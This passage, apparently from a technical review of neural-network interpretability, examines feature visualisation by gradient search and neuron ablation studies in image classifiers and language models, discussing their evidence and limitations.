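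Here $x$ is the network's input, such as an image, and $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation. $R(x)$, the regulariser, is a penalty on inputs that look unnatural in some specified way, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The search has five steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Run the image through the network as far as the neuron and record the activation.
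3. Work backwards from the neuron to the pixels to find the gradient $\partial a / \partial x$. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the activation would rise if the pixel's value increased.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

With a step size $\epsilon$, the fourth step is

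$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\right)$$

Erhan and colleagues rescaled the input after each step to the average length of a training example, instead of using a penalty, so the search could not succeed just by making the input larger. For a neuron in the first layer, the best input under this constraint is a scaled copy of the neuron's read weights. For later layers, the best input cannot be read directly from the weights, and the search could in principle end at many different patterns. They tried nine random starting points per neuron, in small networks trained on handwritten digits or patches of natural images. To their surprise, most searches for a given neuron ended at roughly the same pattern. They concluded that this pattern is a good characterisation of what the neuron does.

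Whether it does depends on which gradient the search follows. Let $r(x)$ be the residual stream that reaches a transformer neuron when the network's input is $x$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = \sigma'\big(w_{\text{in}} \cdot r(x) + b\big)\; J(x)^{\top} w_{\text{in}}$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $r$ with respect to the input. The read weights appear in this expression, and the weights of all the earlier layers enter through $J(x)$. The write weights do not appear, and neither do the later layers or the network's output. This is why a gradient search could not tell apart the three toy networks with write weights of +2, 0 and −2. To do so, a researcher would need a different gradient, that of the output with respect to the activation, which in the toy networks is simply the write weight.

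*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 Google Research post by the developers of the best-known version of the method, says that their earlier visualisations left out "how do these neurons actually connect to what the network does in practice". This gap matters less for a classifier's output units. An output unit's activation is the score for a class, so a visualisation of it shows something that raises that score.

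Gradient search can show which inputs drive a neuron in cases where dataset examples cannot. The toy neurons $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ have identical activations on every example in their data, because $x_3$ is 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ both are. When active, $h$ has gradient $(1, 1, 0)$ and $g$ has gradient $(0, 0, 1)$, so a search on $h$ raises only $x_1$ and $x_2$, while a search on $g$ raises only $x_3$. If the neuron is inactive at the starting point, ReLU has a gradient of zero and the search cannot begin. Maximising the weighted sum before the nonlinearity, as Erhan and colleagues did, avoids this. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that the main reason to prefer optimisation is that it separates the causes of a neuron's activity from things that merely correlate with them.

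The search therefore provides causal evidence about which changes to the input raise the activation. It does not explain how the upstream layers produce the activation, even though the calculation uses their weights. $J(x)$ combines their effects into one matrix, and the search returns only an image. If two networks compute the same function $a(x)$ in different ways, their gradients are equal at every input, and so are their visualisations. For example, a "state capitals" neuron that combines two signals would look the same as one that copies a signal from an earlier layer.

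### Why the search needs regularisers

Maximising the activation alone usually produces noise. The neuron responds strongly to the resulting image, and a classifier may confidently call it a bell pepper, but people see nothing in it. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they think part of the reason is that many image networks skip or pool positions between layers, which produces checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The noise also seems to be related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a photograph of a school bus that a classifier labelled "ostrich" after a small change.

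To get recognisable pictures, researchers have to restrict the search, and each restriction builds in an assumption about what inputs look like.

- **Smoothness.** $R(x)$ can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or the researcher can blur the image at each step. Either reduces the noise, but also discourages sharp edges, which the neuron may really respond to.
- **Robustness to small changes.** The researcher randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so a pattern has to activate the neuron in slightly different positions and sizes.
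- **Resemblance to real images.** The researcher first trains a second network, a generator $G$, to turn a short code $z$ into a realistic image. The search then looks for the code that maximises $a(G(z))$, so it can only find images that the generator is able to produce.

Generators give the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on the toy neurons' data would set $x_3$ to 1 only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both 1. The search would then return $(1, 1, 1)$ for both $h$ and $g$, restoring the coincidence that gradient search was supposed to remove. Olah and colleagues describe the choice of regulariser as a spectrum from unrestricted search to dataset examples. Weaker restrictions avoid misleading correlations but produce inputs unlike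 any the network receives in use.

Weaker regularisers also leave some pictures hard to interpret. Visualisations of a "bell pepper" output often show pieces of pepper scattered over the image instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations, either of which would produce the same picture. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned what a whole pepper looks like, but adding more patches of skin is the easiest way for a pixel-by-pixel search to raise the activation.

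An image optimised to activate one neuron may also activate others. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output may also activate the "impala" output, sometimes more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Researchers can avoid this by maximising the neuron's share of the activity in its layer, but the resulting image then shows what distinguishes the neuron from others in the layer, not necessarily what activates it most.

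### Gradient search on text

Text adds a further problem, because words are discrete. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move "cat" slightly toward "dog" and get another word. Some earlier researchers forced the search to end on actual words. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement. Its method searches over continuous mixtures of all 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary and turns the result into a 768-number vector, like the ones BERT uses for words. The researchers then look for the real words with the closest vectors.

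They applied the method to 924 neurons, about a tenth of the total at the one input position they studied. As in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, a "neuron" here is a coordinate of a layer's output. In each search, they looked for a one-word input and used no regulariser.

| | Constructed input | Most activating real word |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 42.5 | 1.3 |
| Average cosine similarity to the nearest word vector | 0.12 | 1 |

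Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. In BERT's vocabulary, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", so a value of 0.12 suggests no relation in meaning. For one neuron in the last layer, the three words nearest to the constructed input were "contradictory", "conflicting" and the name of a family of beetles. For 99.7% of neurons, the word nearest to the constructed input differed from the word that activated the neuron most.

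Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, and that labels based on words are unfaithful because real words reach only about 3% of a neuron's possible activation. The second claim seems too strong. In normal use, BERT never receives the vectors that gradient search constructs, so the other 97% plays no part in how it processes text. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, like the noise that unregularised searches produce in image networks. If so, their distance from any real word would result from the missing regulariser and be weak evidence about the neurons.

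Searching on groups of neurons worked better. For each of 100 words, the team selected the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, and searched for an input that maximised the group's average activation. The word nearest to the resulting input was never the original word with groups of 10 neurons, but it was in 67% of cases with groups of 250. The team admits that the procedure is somewhat circular, because the word determines which neurons are in the group. Still, the result shows that gradient search can recover a word from BERT if it works on enough neurons at once.

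### Comparing visualisations with photographs

A visualisation and a photograph might activate the same neuron through quite different activity in earlier layers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in Inception-V1, an image classifier often used for such work. They chose units in its output layer because each is known to compute the score for one class. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

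They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and recorded the activations in every layer. They compared pairs of images by rank correlation, which is high when the same units in a layer are the more active ones for both images. They then rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class averaged 1 and two photographs of different classes averaged 0.

The score for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a cat photograph resembled those for a cat visualisation about as much as they resembled those for a pizza photograph. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers because visualisations have unusual colours and textures, but the low scores continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described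 as responding to parts of objects.

One reviewer suggested that the visualisations might fail simply because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a dataset that contains none of the classes the network was trained on. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than a visualisation and a photograph from the original dataset. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore does not explain the result, although visualisations may differ from the training data much more than NINCO does.

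Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how neural networks process natural images. Their result is at least good evidence that an output unit can reach a high activation in more than one way, and that the search may find a way that does not occur with photographs. It is weaker evidence about the units that matter for a class, because the correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those with little influence on the class score. A visualisation could match photographs on a few decisive units and still have a low correlation. The experiment also covered only one network and one visualisation method, and they say that other networks might give different results.

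They also warn that passing their check would not make a visualisation trustworthy. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass because the network processes it much like the photographs, but a viewer would probably label the unit "cow".

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are unrelated to how its units normally behave, with little or no loss of accuracy.

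### What the maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Even a flawless search has a limitation, because the maximum of a function reveals little about its other values. Take two neurons whose input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1x & \text{if } x \le 0.9 \\ 0.09 + 9.1\,(x - 0.9) & \text{if } x > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

This $g$ is unrelated to the earlier toy neuron. The graph of $f$ is a straight line. The graph of $g$ rises slowly to 0.09 and then climbs steeply to 1. Both functions have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a gradient search finds the same minimum and maximum for both.

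| $x$ | $f(x)$ | $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.8, $f$ is near its maximum and $g$ is near its minimum. If all values of $x$ are equally common, $f$ is above 0.5 on half of inputs and $g$ on only about 5.5%. A small network can compute $g$, since $g(x) = 0.1x + 9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$. A search that starts at 0.5 passes close to 0.8 on its way to 1 and calculates the activation there, but the finished visualisation does not show it.

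Geirhos and colleagues prove general results of this kind. They imagine a user who knows which inputs give a unit's lowest and highest activations and what those two values are, which is more than any real search can guarantee. The user then tries to predict the unit's activation on other inputs, using any method.

Proposition 1 says that the user can always guess the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. If $m$ is that halfway value, then for every input $x$

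$$|f(x) - m| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

This guess uses only the two activation values, so the user does not even need to look at the picture.

Theorem 1 shows that, in general, seeing the visualisation does not improve this guarantee. For any prediction method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The proof uses a more extreme pair of functions than $f$ and $g$. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then rises, while the other has reached its maximum by that point. Any prediction for the halfway point is therefore wrong by at least half the range for one of the two.

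Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether the activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Again, for any prediction method and any unit whose activation varies at all, some other unit has the same visualisation, but the method fails on it.

The user might do better by knowing what kind of function the unit computes. Geirhos and colleagues work through a series of such assumptions.

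| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
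| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear (plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear (plus a constant), with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no method works for every unit of that kind, though one may work for some. The functions $f$ and $g$ fit several rows, because both are piecewise linear, always rise and are convex. A limit on the rate of change can help. If the user knew that the activation never changed faster than the input, they could rule out $g$, because only a straight line can get from 0 to 1 within that limit.

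The row for linear units with several inputs is perhaps the most surprising. Suppose a unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the search finds the minimum at $(0, 1)$ and the maximum at $(1, 0)$. The unit might compute $x_1$, which responds to the presence of the first feature, or $1 - x_2$, which responds to the absence of the second. On the input $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ gives an activation of 1 and $1 - x_2$ gives 0.

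These theorems concern what visualisations can guarantee, not how often they mislead in practice. Every unit has a possible counterpart with the same visualisation and different behaviour, but training might rarely produce both. Geirhos and colleagues say that finding out would require a much better theory of what training produces. They add that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so training could easily learn them. They also report preliminary evidence that visualisations work better for simpler units. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret if the first steps of its gradient search ran in a straighter line (absolute rank correlation 0.36). A second measure of straightness, taken over the whole search, showed no relationship.

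### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

Experiments can measure whether visualisations help in practice. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who knows which part of an image activates a unit should be able to predict how the unit's activation will change when that part is hidden. They tested this on more than 300 crowdworkers, using units from nine layers of Inception-V1. As in Network Dissection, a unit was a whole channel.

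In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit. A square patch covered part of each copy, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The participant had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

Participants chose correctly 68% of the time with feature visualisations as the reference images, and 60% of the time with no reference images. They scored 66 to 67% with top-activating photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important area. So visualisations helped a little, but no more than the top-activating photographs that gradient search was meant to improve on.

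The participants without references did better than chance because some answers are easy to guess. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose patch covered a plainer area of the photograph. Lack of effort or expertise does not seem to explain the modest scores. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with visualisations, 73% with top-activating photographs and 62% without references.

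Participants did very well on a few units, including one that apparently responded to yellow and black, but performed close to chance on most. The task is also limited because its square patch of fixed size may cover only part of what a unit responds to. In an earlier experiment, participants chose which of two different photographs activated a unit more. Visualisations helped them, but natural photographs helped more. The benefit from visualisations is compatible with Theorem 2, which allows people to guess correctly for many real units as long as they would guess wrongly for some possible ones.

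In both experiments, the participants predicted only activations, and neither task asked what the unit does to the network's classification.

### Using visualisations to form hypotheses

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and presented it as something to combine with other tools. In one of their examples, the visualisation of a unit in an image network contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had a furry texture, so the researchers changed their hypothesis to fur. The photographs that activated the unit most were broadly consistent with this, and included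 one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

The first picture alone would have led to the wrong label, but rewarding differences between pictures can add irrelevant details, such as eyes. Dataset examples can also include inputs that activate the neuron below its maximum, which a search normally leaves out. For the neurons $f$ and $g$, a single example at $x = 0.8$ would distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and advise researchers always to use it alongside other methods. Researchers studying curve detectors, which are units in image networks that respond to curved lines, used visualisation as one of several tests.

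## Removing selective neurons to see whether they matter

Removing a neuron (ablation) can test whether the rest of the network uses its activation, which top-activating examples and feature visualisations don't show. If a network relies most on its most selective neurons, removing those should do more damage than removing others. Starting in 2018, several groups tested this prediction on image classifiers, and their results seem to conflict.

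### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index of selectivity from neuroscience. They averaged a neuron's activation over the test images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes, the index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

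For activations that are never negative, it runs from 0, when the neuron's average activation is the same for every class, to 1, when the neuron is active for only one class. Here are three neurons in an imaginary network that distinguishes four classes:

| Neuron | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | $\mu_{\max}$ | $\mu_{-\max}$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
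| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.71 |

Neuron B separates animals from vehicles perfectly on average, but it scores lower than A because it does not single out one class. Neuron C's activations are a hundredth of A's, but the two have the same index because the index depends only on ratios. Like other measures based only on activations, the index ignores the write weights.

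### Overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time in three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole channel. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

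The index undervalues units like neuron B, but Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which counts a unit's information about several classes. They concluded that studying selective units, or finding the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for classes and said the result might not hold for features such as textures or parts of objects.

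### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, then measured accuracy for each class separately. The networks they trained included AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, which learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The images that most activated one of its units showed beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class had the same number of test images, so a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points (23/365).

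Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points. More than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

With 365 classes, accuracy on the worst-hit class might fall a lot by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions and measured the damage to the worst-hit class in the same way. Removing single units did more damage than removing random directions. Reading top examples would not necessarily reveal this difference, as the random directions in BERT showed.

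Part of the match between a unit's label and the damage from removing it is automatic. Setting an activation to zero changes nothing on images where it was already zero, so removing a bed detector can only affect images on which it fires. This does not determine how large the effect is or whether it is harmful, and removing a unit often slightly improved accuracy on a few classes. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict, from measures of a unit's selectivity, which class would suffer most from its removal. On new copies of the network, the model was right for 38 to 39% of units, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still less than half.

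*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review co-written by two members of Morcos's team, reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the damage to the worst-hit class when the unit is removed. The review calls this correlation relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

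Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16, another network trained on the 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell that class from the others. Removing the four most important units for "ski resort" lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%.

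| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ranking used training images and the test used different ones, so the result is not just a chance effect of how the units were selected. The other classes showed the same pattern. When each class's own 20 most important units were removed, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%.

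Bau and colleagues identified the four units whose removal most damaged the network's recognition of ski resorts, and only then looked at their Network Dissection labels, which were snow, mountain, house and tree. This shows that the units a class depends on can have sensible labels, but it doesn't show that every unit with a sensible label matters. They also found that the units with the clearest labels tended to be important to many classes. A tree detector, for example, helps the network recognise many kinds of place, so it may well have a low class selectivity index.

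### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation removes a neuron from a network whose other weights have adapted to its presence. It therefore cannot show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

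A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, an $\alpha$ of −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At an index of 0.35, the class that activates a neuron most does so about 2.1 times as strongly as the other classes do on average, and at 0.22 the ratio is about 1.6. When a stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, and even stronger penalties lowered it. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in ResNet18 even at the weakest setting, and at an $\alpha$ of 5 accuracy was about 25%.

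The penalty might only move selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had made those less selective too, except in the last layers. So image classifiers can do well with little class selectivity. This does not show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network are unused, because the penalty produces a different network, which may solve the problem in another way.

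Ordinary training produces a lot of selectivity, which is puzzling if selectivity is largely unnecessary. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). Average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in all but the last of the network's four main groups of layers. In two of the first three groups, removing the most selective neurons clearly did more damage early in training than later, although removing neurons in random order did even more damage at every stage. In the last group, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing neurons in random order.

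Ranadive and colleagues also applied a strong selectivity penalty, an $\alpha$ of −20, to the first three groups. Final accuracy was significantly lower if the penalty started before training, but hardly changed if it started after one or more epochs. They conclude that selective neurons help at the very beginning of training, and that those in the earlier layers of a trained network are left over from that period. Such a strong penalty may have disrupted the first epoch in other ways, and strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also lowered accuracy. But if their conclusion is right, a neuron can have an accurate label because of something it did early in training and no longer does.

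The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. Removing a unit that helps with only a few classes barely changes accuracy averaged over hundreds of them. At least in ResNet-50, selective units also matter more in the last layers, which have to separate the classes. The index measures selectivity for classes, whereas the bed and snow units respond to objects that occur in several classes. None of the studies supports inferring a neuron's importance from its selectivity alone.

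### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron belongs to a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a fixed number of values as it goes. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network's 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews one character at a time. A threshold on the sentiment neuron's final value distinguished positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

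Radford and colleagues suggest that the unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains. The two figures do not establish this, because adding other units to the classifier would also improve it very little if they carried the same information. Training a classifier on the other 4,095 units would be a better test.

They also fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. Samples with +1 included "Best hammock ever!", and samples with −1 included "A waste of time and money." Every sample with −1 contained negative sentences, though some also contained positive ones. So the rest of the network does respond to this unit. Normally, however, the unit's value follows the sentiment of the passage instead of staying at one extreme, so the experiment does not show how much the network depends on the unit for ordinary predictions.

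Donnelly and Roegiest tested that dependence in 2019 by removing the unit. Leavitt and Morcos call the effects on performance equivocal, and Ranadive and colleagues call them mixed. One possible explanation is that other units carry the same information. Another is that sentiment matters for only a few characters, because most characters in a review follow from spelling and grammar. After "The film was terri", sentiment helps to predict whether the word is "terrible" or "terrific", but a worse prediction there would barely change performance averaged over all characters.

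### What to put in the neuron's place

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Researchers commonly use zero, the neuron's mean activation, or its activation on another randomly chosen input (resampling). Suppose the toy neuron $h$, which outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, has a write weight of +2. If both are present in a quarter of inputs, its mean activation is 0.25.

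| Replacement | Change in output when both features are present | Change in output otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 0 |
| Mean (0.25) | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Value from a random input | −2 in three quarters of cases, 0 in the rest | +2 in a quarter of cases, 0 in the rest |

Setting a neuron's activation to zero shows what would happen if the neuron never fired, but this can exaggerate its importance. If a neuron output 5 on every input, setting it to zero might badly damage the network, even though the neuron carries no information about the input. Replacing its activation with its mean, which is also 5, would change nothing.

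Replacing $h$ with its mean also has a drawback, because later layers receive 0.25, a value that $h$ never outputs. Resampling uses only values that $h$ does output, but the result depends on the draw, so it has to be averaged over many draws. The two methods give the same average result when later layers are linear, but not otherwise. For example, a later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h - 1)$ always outputs 0 when $h$ is replaced with its mean, but outputs 1 a quarter of the time when $h$ is resampled.

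Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units from their CIFAR-10 networks, setting the units' activations either to zero or to their mean. Using the mean was significantly more damaging, so they used zero in their experiments. Perhaps zero did less damage because ReLU units often output zero, so later layers had often received it during training.

### When removal changes nothing

An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the neuron does nothing, for example because another neuron may be redundant with it. Suppose two copies of $h$ feed a later part of the network that outputs $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$. If both features are present, removing either copy leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this kind of redundancy in an image classifier, where several units represent the same features. Leavitt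 and Morcos also mention work by Amjad and colleagues (2018), in which ablating single units made selectivity look unimportant, but ablating groups suggested that it was useful.

Later layers can also compensate for a missing part. Let $s$ be another signal that is 1 when both features are present, and let the output be

$$y = h + \mathrm{ReLU}(s - h)$$

When both features are present in the intact network, $h$ is 1, the second term is 0, and $h$ supplies the whole output. If a researcher sets $h$ to 0, the second term rises to 1 and $y$ stays the same, so the ablation misses the neuron's contribution. Holding the second term at 0 while removing $h$ would reveal it.

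McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads from models of various families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the loss. Part of it came from rescaling the residual stream before the output, which enlarges everything that remains if removing a head makes the vector shorter. Both studies removed attention layers or heads, so neither shows how often networks compensate for the loss of one neuron.

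### Ablating neurons in language models

In current language models, the effect of a single neuron can be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) covers a model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Removing one typically changed the model's loss on its written reasoning by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 or so that rounding alone could cause. The researchers then removed 50 groups of 100 neurons. The loss rose for 90% of the groups, although the neurons' individual effects added up to a fall for every group. They conclude that individual effects do not add up to the effect of the group. However, the individual effects were too small to measure reliably, so their sums may consist partly of accumulated error.

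Some neurons seem to be exceptions. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a handful of critical neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities, while masking 1,000 others in the feed-forward layers causes only moderate changes. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), zeroing the two to four top-ranked emotion neurons in each layer produced most of the effect, and zeroing up to 128 added little. However, that study measured the effect on a direction in the residual stream associated with the emotion, not on the text the model produced.

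Most recent studies remove sets of neurons. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) selected neurons as a labelling method would, by finding those whose activation on a text correlated with how story-like the text was. They found 2,534 in GPT-2 Small, 3,470 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,157 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then ablated each set and measured the model's loss on 394 other texts that people had rated.

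| Model | Correlation between rise in loss and story-likeness, selected neurons | Same, random sets of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The selected neurons therefore affect the models' predictions, especially on stories. Some of the correlation comes from the method itself, because setting a neuron to zero removes more activation on stories if the neuron is more active there. Random sets do not control for this. A stricter comparison would use neurons that are just as active on stories but do not track story-likeness in general, or would replace activations with their mean instead of zero. Liu and colleagues make causal claims only about each set as a whole.

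*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharper separation in six models. Removing neurons selective for a language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models could still largely reason, but their text contained grammatical errors. Removing neurons for physical reasoning left the text grammatical but made the conclusions wrong. The researchers chose the neurons by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each activation affects the task. The study is therefore good evidence that the models contain specialised groups of neurons, but it does not test whether labelling neurons by their activations would identify those groups.

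Neurons that look selective can also matter little. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), the researchers removed neurons that seemed selective for the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) from models of four sizes. Overall scores at identifying semantic roles changed by −1.0, −1.2, −0.2 and +5.8 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run with a starting score below 8%, so the differences may be noise. The researchers also fine-tuned the models after the removal, so the remaining neurons could have compensated.

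### What a large effect leaves open

Even when removing a neuron does a lot of damage, it may not show how the network uses the neuron. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a bedroom 5 for "bedroom" and 4 for "living room". If a neuron that responds to beds adds 2 to the bedroom score, removing it leaves 3 against 4. If it subtracts 2 from the living-room score, removing it leaves 5 against 6. Either way, the classifier wrongly chooses "living room", so accuracy falls by the same amount. The neuron might also act through a later neuron that combines beds with something else, such as bedside lamps.

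Bau and colleagues removed 20 units associated with trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. This erased more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. Where trees had hidden part of a building, the network filled it in. When the researchers forced 20 door units to be active at a chosen place, a door appeared if the place was suitable, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. The same activation could produce different doors, or none, depending on the location. Later layers must therefore combine the door units' activity with information about the surroundings, but the experiment does not show how.

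## Testing descriptions by changing the neuron in language models

Ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing whether its label is right. To test a label by intervening, a researcher first has to turn it into a prediction about the model's behaviour, usually in one of several ways. Forcing the neuron labelled "state capitals" to be active might make the model write about state capitals. Removing it might make the model worse at naming them. If the prompt is "Sacramento is the capital of", giving the neuron the activation it has on "Austin" might change the answer from California to Texas. Each prediction adds an assumption about how the rest of the model uses the neuron's output, so a label can accurately describe the inputs that activate the neuron and still fail all three tests.

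### Swapping activations between prompts

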